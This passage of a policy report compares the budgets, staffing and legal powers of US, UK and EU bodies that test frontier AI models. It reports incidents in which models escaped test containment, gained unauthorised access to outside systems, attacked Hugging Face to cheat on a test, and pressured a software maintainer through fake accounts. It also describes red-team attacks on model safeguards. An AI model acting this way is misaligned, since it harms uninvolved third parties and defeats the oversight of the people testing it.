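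### The voluntary pact of September

On September 29, 2026, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump signed a voluntary accord with technology executives at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signatories as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk.

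Each company agreed to set up "robust internal controls", have an independent external auditor assess whether they work, and create a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning these steps into law later. Trump also planned a board of about ten people to oversee the arrangement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

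External audit adds to a company's own checks, but under the accord as reported, the company works with the auditor and its own directors read the result. Public officials need not see the report or repeat any of the tests. This comes close to deference, and it leaves the government with the same problem the Securities and Exchange Commission had before 2008, when it supervised investment banks through a voluntary programme from which they could withdraw.

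Lack of money may have made the pact more attractive. The pact needed no appropriation, and a centre with a few dozen people at most could not have audited the controls of six large companies. But the administration did not first ask Congress for the staff to do so, and Trump praised the companies for "self-policing", which suggests that he preferred this approach. By November the administration had not explained how it would check whether the companies kept their promises. A ten-member board without investigators would have to rely on the companies' own accounts.

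### The House bill

The centre exists because successive administrations chose to keep it, and a future one could close it. A bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would put it into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on June 25, 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

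The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year, and could appropriate less. Obernolte himself called $20 million "insufficient" for everything the centre would have to do. He offered an amendment to raise the figure to $100 million, then withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know the right amount. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported some increase but did not want the funding question to endanger the bill.

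The bill also caps the number of "critical technical experts" the centre may hire. Obernolte proposed removing the cap but withdrew that amendment too. This limit could matter more than the budget for a testing body. A centre with $100 million and a low cap would have to spend much of the money on contractors, and would have fewer staff able to judge the contractors' work.

The bill is not known to have advanced beyond the committee vote. It will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. In late November, the centre was still using the name the administration gave it, which also suggests that the bill had not become law.

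Its fate may depend on a larger deal. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have also drafted a broad framework that would give the centre a legal basis, set safety provisions for frontier models and override many state AI laws. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August another Democrat, Suhas Subramanyam, sought a September committee session on the FRONTIER Act, a wider AI bill, and wanted to add rules on containing models. Such a deal could leave the country with a better-funded testing centre but fewer enforcers. Whether that would be an improvement depends on what powers the federal law creates in exchange for the state powers it removes.

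### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC enforces consumer-protection and competition law across most of the economy. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer-protection law, in an investigation it had begun that summer. CBS News, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, reported that the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. These steps are part of gathering evidence and do not mean that the agency has found a breach.

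The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has far more money and power than the testing centre. It had about $426 million in fiscal 2025. Much of its budget comes from fees that companies pay when they notify the government of large mergers, and most of the rest comes from taxpayers. AI developers pay no special charge. The agency had about 1,300 employees at the start of that fiscal year, most of them lawyers, economists and investigators, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told Congress that he planned to cut the number to about 1,100. The FTC created an Office of Technology in 2023 to give its staff technical help, but the office began with only around a dozen technologists, who also had to cover privacy, data security and online advertising. Their federal salaries are capped at much the same level as those of NIST's engineers.

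The FTC can demand internal test results that the centre can only request, but the FTC may struggle to see what is missing from them. Borrowing the centre's engineers could help, but developers might stop giving the centre early access if they expected its findings to be used in an enforcement case, and they might test less themselves, as McCarty's model predicts. A legal duty to test and to give access would remove much of that difficulty, but no federal law imposes one.

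The FTC's main legal tool is a ban on "unfair or deceptive" practices. Broadly, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Deception, where a company tells the public one thing and does another, is usually easier to prove. The FTC could therefore pursue a developer that promised certain safeguards and did not use them. This might give the September pact some legal force if a company publicly claimed to follow it and did not. However, a developer can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

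The FTC's penalties are weaker than its reputation suggests. It usually cannot impose a civil fine for a first deceptive act, and in 2021 the Supreme Court's decision in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* removed the route it had most often used to recover consumers' money. The agency normally obtains an order governing the company's future conduct. Breaking that order can be very expensive. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over alleged violations of an earlier privacy order. In the deterrence formula, *F* is therefore small for the first breach and may be huge for the second, which is the wrong order for deterring a company that is about to release a dangerous model.

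Politics also affects enforcement. Trump removed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, so commissioners from the president's own party now decide whether to open or drop a case against a developer. The 2026 investigation shows that such a commission can still act against large AI companies, but not how consistently it will do so.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on a new model's risks when they release it. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if there is an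 imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, which helps the state get better information at little expense.

Under SB 53, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. The law creates no dedicated inspectorate, sets no number of technical staff and charges developers no fees, so taxpayers bear the cost. The attorney general's department has a budget of more than $1 billion a year, but most of that goes on criminal justice and other state business. The law also doesn't give officials a general right to test a model. They receive the developer's account of its own tests and can punish a false statement only if they can recognise it as false.

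New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its duties are now close to California's, but it sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents. The legislature's original version allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after she and legislators agreed on changes, which included cutting these maximums to $1 million and $3 million. The changes moved the law in the direction developers wanted, but they also brought it into line with California's. That is a legitimate aim, so the changes alone are not evidence of capture.

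The most important difference is a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services that can make rules. Governor Hochul announced that it would "assess" large frontier developers, which could mean examining them or charging them. The amended Act appears to provide for both, since it requires developers to file disclosure statements and has the department recover the office's running costs from them in proportionate shares. The department already funds itself largely by charging the banks and insurers it supervises.

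An industry fee means the office has to compete less for public money each year, and the fee can rise as the work grows. But the office will hire on New York's public salary scale, so the fee alone does not solve the problem of pay, nor does it guarantee that qualified people will apply. The Act sets neither a budget nor a number of engineers. The number of engineers the office hires in 2027 will be a better guide to its capacity than its source of income.

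Neither state's penalties are large for companies of this size. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million of revenue roughly every eight minutes and $3 million in less than half an hour. A prosecutor could allege several violations at once, but the maximum penalty for a single breach could easily be less than the gain from releasing a model one day earlier. In that case, the penalty would not deter a company even if it were certain to be caught.

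Both laws also face federal opposition. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but a court could block either law and Congress could override both. State officials therefore have to decide whether to hire specialists to enforce laws that may not last.

### Reference figures

| Measure | CAISSI | FTC | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
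|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | Up to $10 million, fiscal 2026 | About $426 million, fiscal 2025, for all its work | None set in the law | None set in the law |
| Technical staff | No published figure; about 18 to 36 at the pay ceiling (estimated) | About a dozen technologists when its technology office began | None set in the law | None set in the law |
| Top technical pay | $197,200 salary, with few exceptions | About the same | State pay scale | State pay scale |
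| Power to compel | None; developers give access by agreement | Can demand documents and testimony; fines mainly for breaking an earlier order | Mandatory reports; up to $1 million per violation | Mandatory reports and rule-making; up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who pays | Taxpayers; partners contribute work | Merger filing fees and taxpayers | Taxpayers | Large frontier developers, under the amended Act |
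| Legal status | No statute of its own; House bill approved in committee | Permanent agency; investigation opened in 2026 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

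## The United Kingdom: a better-funded testing institute

Britain spends several times as much as the United States on testing frontier models, and it pays its engineers more than the usual civil service scales allow. But the AI Security Institute has no more legal power over developers than its American counterpart, and in September 2026 it lost early access to at least one important new model.

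### From a £100 million taskforce to a regular budget

In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute that November and the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The £100 million was a starting fund rather than an annual budget. The taskforce could also hire faster and pay more than government departments usually can. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, reported in September 2023 that the department had only one full-time researcher on frontier AI when he arrived.

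The institute is now a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so taxpayers fund it through the department's research budget. DSIT (2025) allotted it £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four financial years, to 2029/30, to "maintain current operations". The fall after the first year was 9 per cent in cash terms. If inflation were 2 per cent a year, the £60 million for 2029/30 would buy what £56.5 million buys in 2026/27. Meanwhile the models would become more capable, and testing them would probably take longer.

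A year later the government added money. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on October 24, includes an additional £120 million for the institute. The line announcing the sum gives no period, so its effect on the annual budget is uncertain:

| If the £120 million covers | Extra per year | Annual budget |
|---|---|---|
| Four years, 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £30 million | £90 million |
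| Three years, 2027/28 to 2029/30 | £40 million | £100 million |
| Two years, 2027/28 and 2028/29 | £60 million | £120 million, then £60 million again |

Short-term funding would be harder to use well, because the institute could not safely offer permanent jobs with it. Prime Minister Andy Burnham later spoke of £500 million in the same Budget, but that figure also covers cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

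### Pay, hiring and departures

The institute gets round the civil service pay scale by adding a "technical allowance" to an ordinary base salary. Most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000, according to the AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, a job advert with a closing date of August 30, 2026. The advert gives the full scale:

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total pay |
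|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

At the top level, the allowance is nearly as large as the base salary. The institute also makes a pension contribution of 28.97 per cent of base salary, excluding the allowance. This adds about £21,600 a year at level 7.

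At $1.33 to the pound, the top salary is about $193,000, just under the American federal ceiling. Adding the pension brings it to about $222,000, a little less than half of what Anthropic spends on the average employee's salary and benefits. The job does not come with shares. Anthropic's average covers all its offices, and London salaries tend to be lower than Californian ones, so the gap for a job in London may be smaller.

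A larger budget would not close this gap unless the government also changed its pay policy. Employing 100 people at level 5 costs an estimated £13 million a year in pay and pension contributions, roughly a fifth of a £60 million budget. Doubling their pay would add £11 million, which the institute could probably afford with the October money, but ministers would have to defend paying a mid-level engineer more than the Prime Minister. The institute could not afford to match the shares Anthropic gives its staff as well on any of the likelier budgets.

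The AI Security Institute has nonetheless recruited well. It says on its website that it has more than 100 technical staff, as well as policy, operations and strategy teams, but it gives no total headcount. If 2 per cent of Anthropic's employees work on safety, evaluations and compliance, that company alone has about as many people doing such work as the institute has for all the developers it tests combined.

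Several of the institute's leaders came from AI companies. In mid-2026 its chief technology officer was Jade Leung, who had led the governance team at OpenAI. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. People with this experience know what records a developer keeps and which ones to ask for, so they help with the information gap as well as the staffing gap. They may also share their former colleagues' assumptions, a risk Kwak calls cultural capture. There is no public evidence that this has softened the institute's findings.

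Hiring is formally open to most nationalities, and the advert encourages people to apply even if they do not meet the civil service's standard nationality rules. But the job requires a security clearance, which normally depends on five years' residence in the UK. An engineer in San Francisco considering a role like this may find the clearance a bigger obstacle than the pay.

There is little evidence on departures from the institute. Leung gave up the full-time post at the end of September 2026 because of personal circumstances but stayed on as vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute also replaced its interim director during the year. Two leadership changes in a few months are disruptive, but they do not show that staff leave for better pay. Turnover rates at each pay level, along with data on where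 people went next, would show whether the institute has a retention problem.

### What the money buys

The institute has priority access to public computing programmes worth more than £1.5 billion, which it does not have to fund from its own budget. This access helps most with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Developers usually keep closed models on their own servers, so testers need their permission to use those models before release.

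The AI Security Institute needed no such permission for one of its most useful findings, a comparison of the hacking skills of open-weight and closed models. It reports that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. Governments can use this lag to estimate roughly how long they have before a dangerous skill seen in a closed model appears in one whose safeguards users can remove.

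Pre-release tests depend on the developer, and OpenAI described one set in some detail in September 2025. The institute's staff tried to defeat the safeguards meant to stop people from using ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, and GPT-5 to make biological weapons. OpenAI released the two products in July and August 2025. Testing began in May, about two months before the first launch, though the testers may not have had the final version for all of that time.

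The testers had far more access than customers do. OpenAI gave them model versions trained not to refuse requests, prototypes of safeguards it had not released, and the written reasoning of the model that monitors conversations for danger. It also switched off some protections so the testers could examine the others separately. The institute sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI fixed some by changing the product. For others, it improved how it enforced its policies or retrained the classifiers, the programs that screen requests and answers.

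Public employees themselves attacked the safeguards, and OpenAI changed its product as a result, which is the opposite of deference. This also fits badly with McCarty's model, in which the agency can learn only from what the firm does. But OpenAI wrote this account of the tests, and it alone decided which weaknesses to fix and when to release the product.

Testing also creates risks that cost money to control. In July 2026, during the institute's cybersecurity evaluations, models took unauthorised actions against real people who had nothing to do with the tests. The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. The institute found no real-world harm. It published an incident report,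 tightened the isolation and monitoring of its test systems, and investigated why the model had acted this way. Anthropic analysed the incident separately.

The incident was a serious failure of containment by one of the best-resourced public testers in the world. A smaller body running equally dangerous tests would have fewer people to build secure systems and watch them. Part of any increase in a tester's budget therefore has to go to containment, even though that spending produces no extra findings. The incident also gave outsiders accounts of a model's misconduct from both a public body and the company that built it, which is rare.

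### Access by consent

When the government set up the institute in 2023, it said the institute was not a regulator. The institute has no statute of its own and cannot demand a model, order a developer to fix a weakness, delay a release or impose a fine. British regulators have legal powers, such as the Information Commissioner's power to demand information about the use of personal data, but Parliament did not design those powers for testing whether an unreleased model can help with a cyberattack.

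The weakness of this position became obvious in September 2026. Early that month Anthropic left the institute out of its pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1, the first time it had done so, according to Kelly (2026) in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. On September 22 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House's request to withhold new models from the British testers covered all three, according to Politico reporting relayed by Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

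The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior American official justified it partly by saying "they're American companies". Anthropic said it was working with the US government to give more partners access, including some abroad, as quickly as possible.

On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Two days later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unresolved whether the unpublished American testing framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

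The institute lost access at the request of the US government, which spends an eighth as much on its own testing centre. Lack of money was not the cause, since the institute had the staff, the computing and a record of useful work. The episode is also not good evidence of resistance by the companies, because the pressure came from Washington. A voluntary agreement can fail for reasons that neither the tester nor the developer controls.

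A British law might have helped, but only partly. Parliament could make testing a condition of offering a model in the UK, which would let the institute delay a release in Britain but not in the United States. A developer given conflicting instructions by the two governments might launch later in Britain, the much smaller market.

A legal duty backed by penalties could also make developers less forthcoming, just as American developers might share less with their testing centre if the FTC could use its findings. One answer is to require a minimum level of access and leave deeper cooperation voluntary, though a minimum that is easy to meet could soon become the norm.

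### The directors' letter and the missing law

The institute can still influence policy by telling ministers what it finds. Its two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), gave its strongest public warning in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, dated November 29 and published the next day at Burnham's request.

The directors believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They wrote that AI systems improving themselves without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", because companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. They saw "significant limitations" in present safety techniques and no reliable evidence that these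 would be adequate for much more capable systems.

The institute depends on developers' goodwill, so it has a reason to avoid offending them. Its blunt letter is therefore evidence that it hasn't become their mouthpiece. That evidence is limited, because the warning concerned the whole industry and some developers' own leaders say similar things. Criticism of one company's model just before its launch would be a harder test of the institute's independence.

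Burnham acted on the letter within a day. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announces a cabinet committee on AI, which Burnham will chair, and a plan to seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. He proposed, among other principles, that companies developing AI should report incidents quickly and that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. The institute is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. For now, Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluations.

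He did not announce a duty to accept that help. The governing Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to bring in binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, but Parliament had not passed such a law by the time of the letter. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Burnham promised on November 30, would toughen security rules for essential services, extend them to data centres and managed IT providers, and require serious attacks to be reported within 24 hours. As the Prime Minister's Office describes it, the bill would not require developers to submit models for testing.

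### Company credits for a biosecurity lab

When the government announced the institute's extra £120 million, it also announced a separate AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The government is putting in £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million between them.

The companies' share is credits and model access rather than cash (Stan, 2026, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*). OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, and access to its most capable relevant models (Cabinet Office, 2026, *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*). Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, model access and technical support.

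The access may be more useful to the lab than the credits. Developers restrict what ordinary customers can ask about dangerous pathogens, so a lab working on defences could find that the best models refuse to answer its most important questions. An arrangement for trusted users removes that restriction. The credits let the lab run large experiments without spending its public money on them.

The £200 million figure probably overstates what the companies are giving up. If, for illustration, a developer spends 40p on computing for every £1 it charges, £100 million of credits would cost it £40 million, or less if the lab doesn't use them all. Credits cannot pay a biologist's salary or buy laboratory equipment, so the lab has to cover those with the government's £100 million and any philanthropic money it can raise.

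The lab is likely to become somewhat dependent on the models it can use for free, because its researchers will build software and working methods around them and switching later would take time. When the credits run out, the lab will have to pay the full price, find another supplier or do less. Its partnerships with Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that builds AI models for biology, should give it some alternatives.

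The lab will be an independent non-profit, separate from the institute, and will not regulate or test developers for the government. The credits are therefore not an industry fee, and nothing suggests that they affect the institute's findings. They could still influence ministers, who might hesitate to impose strict rules on two companies that supply a national defence project. Unlike the fees that drug companies must pay their regulators, the credits are voluntary, so a company could decline to renew them. A published contract guaranteeing access for a fixed number of years, whatever laws Parliament passed, would reduce the risk of influence.

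### Reference figures

| Measure | AI Security Institute |
|---|---|
| Annual budget | £66 million in 2025/26; £60 million a year planned to 2029/30, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 |
| Technical staff | More than 100 |
| Top technical pay | £145,000, plus about £21,600 in pension contributions |
| Power to compel | None; developers give access by agreement |
| Who pays | Taxpayers |
| Legal status | Directorate of a government department, with no statute of its own |

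## The European Union: strong legal powers and few technical staff

The European Union is the only one of the three governments with an explicit legal power to make a frontier developer open its models to a public tester. The European Commission's AI Office gained that power and the power to fine on August 2, 2026. At that time, the unit responsible for the most advanced models had about 40 people, fewer than half the technical staff of the British institute.

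### The powers

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI models began to apply in August 2025. For a year the Commission could discuss those duties with developers but could not investigate breaches, order changes or impose fines, as Soares explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes the four articles that changed this:

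- Article 91 lets the office demand documents and information, such as technical documentation and reports on a model.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access for the purpose. It can use this power when the information it has is insufficient, or when the Scientific Panel, a group of outside experts, formally warns of a systemic risk.
- Article 93 lets it require a developer to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also make a developer's own promises legally binding.
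- Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, or €15 million if that is higher.

Article 101 sets a single ceiling for all these failures, including refusing information or access, and The EU AI Act Newsletter's *The August Countdown* also applies the 3 per cent figure to them. Christoph gives a lower limit of 1 per cent for refusing information or access, which would make it cheaper to hide a problem than to admit it.

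Three per cent of OpenAI's 2025 revenue is about $390 million. A fine on Anthropic in 2027 could exceed $1 billion, since the company took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since August 10, specifies what access the office may request to an AI model. This includes the model's source code, its weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves) and the servers that run it. The office may also ask to inspect and alter the system while using it, and to have every level of access that the developer's employees have. It may set minimum speeds to ensure that the connection is fast enough for serious testing.

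The office can make the developer switch off logs that record the testers' activity if the integrity of an evaluation requires it. This helps an agency that has too little computing power and has to test on the developer's machines. With the logs on, the developer could learn which weaknesses the agency looks for and fix only those.

In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the EU market before opening formal proceedings if it has made a preliminary finding of a breach. An ordinary case takes longer because the developer gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings and may see the Commission's file. The AI Office therefore needs lawyers as well as engineers.

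Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) therefore advises companies to check which of their models are already subject to the office's enforcement. The later deadline matters little for frontier developers because they often replace their main models.

### How many people use them

Published staff counts for the AI Office range from 36 to more than 140, mainly because they cover different dates and different parts of the office.

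| Date | Group counted | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Whole office | About 85, of whom about 30 worked on the AI Act |
| About September 2025 | Whole office | More than 125 |
| 2026, before August | Whole office | More than 140 |
| 2026, before August | Safety unit | More than 40 |
| July 28, 2026 | Unit that evaluates advanced models | 36 |
| End of July 2026 | Safety unit and compliance unit together | 71 |
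| During 2027 (planned) | Safety unit and compliance unit together | About 40 more |

The earliest count comes from Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who was campaigning for a larger office. The figures of 140 and 40 come from a parliamentary reply by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Virkkunen said most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

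*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives the lower figure for what is almost certainly the same unit. Departures could explain the difference, or one count may include staff on loan from national governments. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives the combined figure of 71, which would leave 30 to 35 people in the compliance unit. The other half of the office mostly promotes AI research and the use of AI in Europe, so the total of 140 overstates how many people supervise developers.

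The safety unit has about 20 technical staff if "most" means just over half, and it cannot have many more than 40. The compliance unit may have a few more. The 40 planned posts would bring the two units to about 111 people if nobody left.

Since a 2026 amendment to the Act, the office has also supervised AI systems whose provider built the underlying model, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms. Many of the new staff may therefore work on chatbots and search engines rather than evaluations of frontier models.

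### Why hiring is difficult

Job adverts in 2025 offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. EU staff pay an EU tax on their salaries instead of national income tax, and because the EU tax is usually lower, they usually keep more of their pay. Even so, the top of the range is just over a quarter of what Anthropic spends on the average employee's salary and benefits, and well below the British institute's maximum of about $193,000. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Transformer that the salaries would look good in almost any other sector.

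The office's staff must be EU citizens, while the British institute can hire people of most nationalities. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that there was probably also an unwritten political wish for a mix of nationalities. These restrictions further shrink a pool of candidates that is already small because many European specialists have moved to the United States or London. Higher pay might bring some of those specialists to Brussels, but the office still could not hire an American engineer.

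Recruitment takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced in August 2026 that Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, had the job.

The office has still attracted good people, including researchers from Oxford, Google and the British institute. At least two of its staff moved the other way in 2025, which is too few to establish a trend but a noticeable loss for such a small team.

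The Scientific Panel avoids some of these limits. Its 60 members include Canadians, Americans and Britons, with no more than three from any one country, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. They have expertise in evaluation, cyberattacks and computing that the office would struggle to hire. However, most work full-time elsewhere, usually in universities, so they can advise on a test or carry one out occasionally but cannot supervise ten companies every week.

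### What the office has done so far

Until August 2026 the office relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which developers explain how they assess and reduce risks. It planned to continue and perhaps intensify these dialogues, and to use formal powers where dialogue was not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

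The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after its powers began, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk, the AI Act's category for the most capable models, had to answer extra questions, which Virkkunen described in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

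More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright. They had either failed to publish a summary of their training data or ignored informal enquiries. A company that does not answer a first request receives a second, and can then face a fine for not replying.

Some developers got no request because the office had already been in close contact with them. That is a sensible way to use few staff, provided that the informal answers were complete. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about incidents in which their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which cites Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). On October 9 the Commission also called a special meeting of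 the Scientific Panel about models escaping their developers' control.

By early December there was no publicly known evaluation under Article 92, order under Article 93 or fine. Four months is too short to call this weak enforcement. The office's first steps resemble the Commission's early work under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months but imposed no fines in the first year.

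### How far it relies on developers' own tests

The *EU AI Act* makes the developer the main tester. Article 55 requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it, try to break its safeguards, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, say that testing may be done internally or by independent outsiders (text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

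Most of these developers have signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary document describing how to meet the duties. The Commission has said that it will place more trust in signatories and that other developers can expect more requests and more detailed questions. Meta is the best-known large developer that has not signed.

This arrangement creates a risk that the office will defer to signatories, because signing the Code shows what a developer has promised, not whether its tests are any good. The arrangement also saves the office time that it could spend checking companies that have promised less. The two effects would be easier to weigh if the office published how many tests it had rerun for signatories and non-signatories. The office rejected voluntary documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed the Code. This is evidence that it does not accept everything signatories submit,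 although asking for more documents is different from rerunning a test.

The safety unit probably has enough people to repeat some tests. Suppose ten developers each release four important models a year, and five people need two months to repeat the main evaluations of one model. Checking all 40 models would take 400 person-months, or about 33 evaluators working full-time for a year. Checking one in four would take about eight. With these invented numbers, a unit with 20 technical staff could check a sample but not every release, and it would need most of its remaining engineers for security questions and incidents.

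The drafting of the Code also raises a question about industry influence. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, found that nearly half the organisations invited to special workshops for model developers were American companies, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter's *AI Office Tender*. About 350 other organisations had more limited access. Google complained that other groups heavily outnumbered model developers in the wider process.

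Workshops for developers will include many American companies because most large developers are American. The finding shows unequal access, which does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. Five days later OpenAI said that its own models were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026). They were its flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, and a powerful unreleased model.

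OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills in an environment that was meant to be secure. The models used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then attacked Hugging Face's systems to cheat on the test, according to Stan. In a separate case that summer, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post. Other accounts contradict this. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) write in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI disclosed the events to the AI Office. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, an anonymous online article and so a weak source, quotes a Commission official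 as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission before the public knew.

Bastians and Herbosch conclude that the Act required OpenAI to report this incident but may not cover future ones, because it exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. According to *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, the exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, but that term refers to planned trials outside the laboratory, with human participants and official approval. An unplanned escape onto the internet does not fit well into either pre-market research or real-world testing.

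Some lawyers argue that the exemption puts the developers' tests beyond the office's reach. The Commission can reasonably reply that Article 55 covers risks that stem from the "development" of a model as well as from its use, and that under a recital, developers are expected to act when development causes a serious incident. This reply is stronger for Sol, which was already OpenAI's flagship product, than for the unreleased model. An escape involving only unreleased models would therefore be a harder case for the Commission, even if it did more damage.

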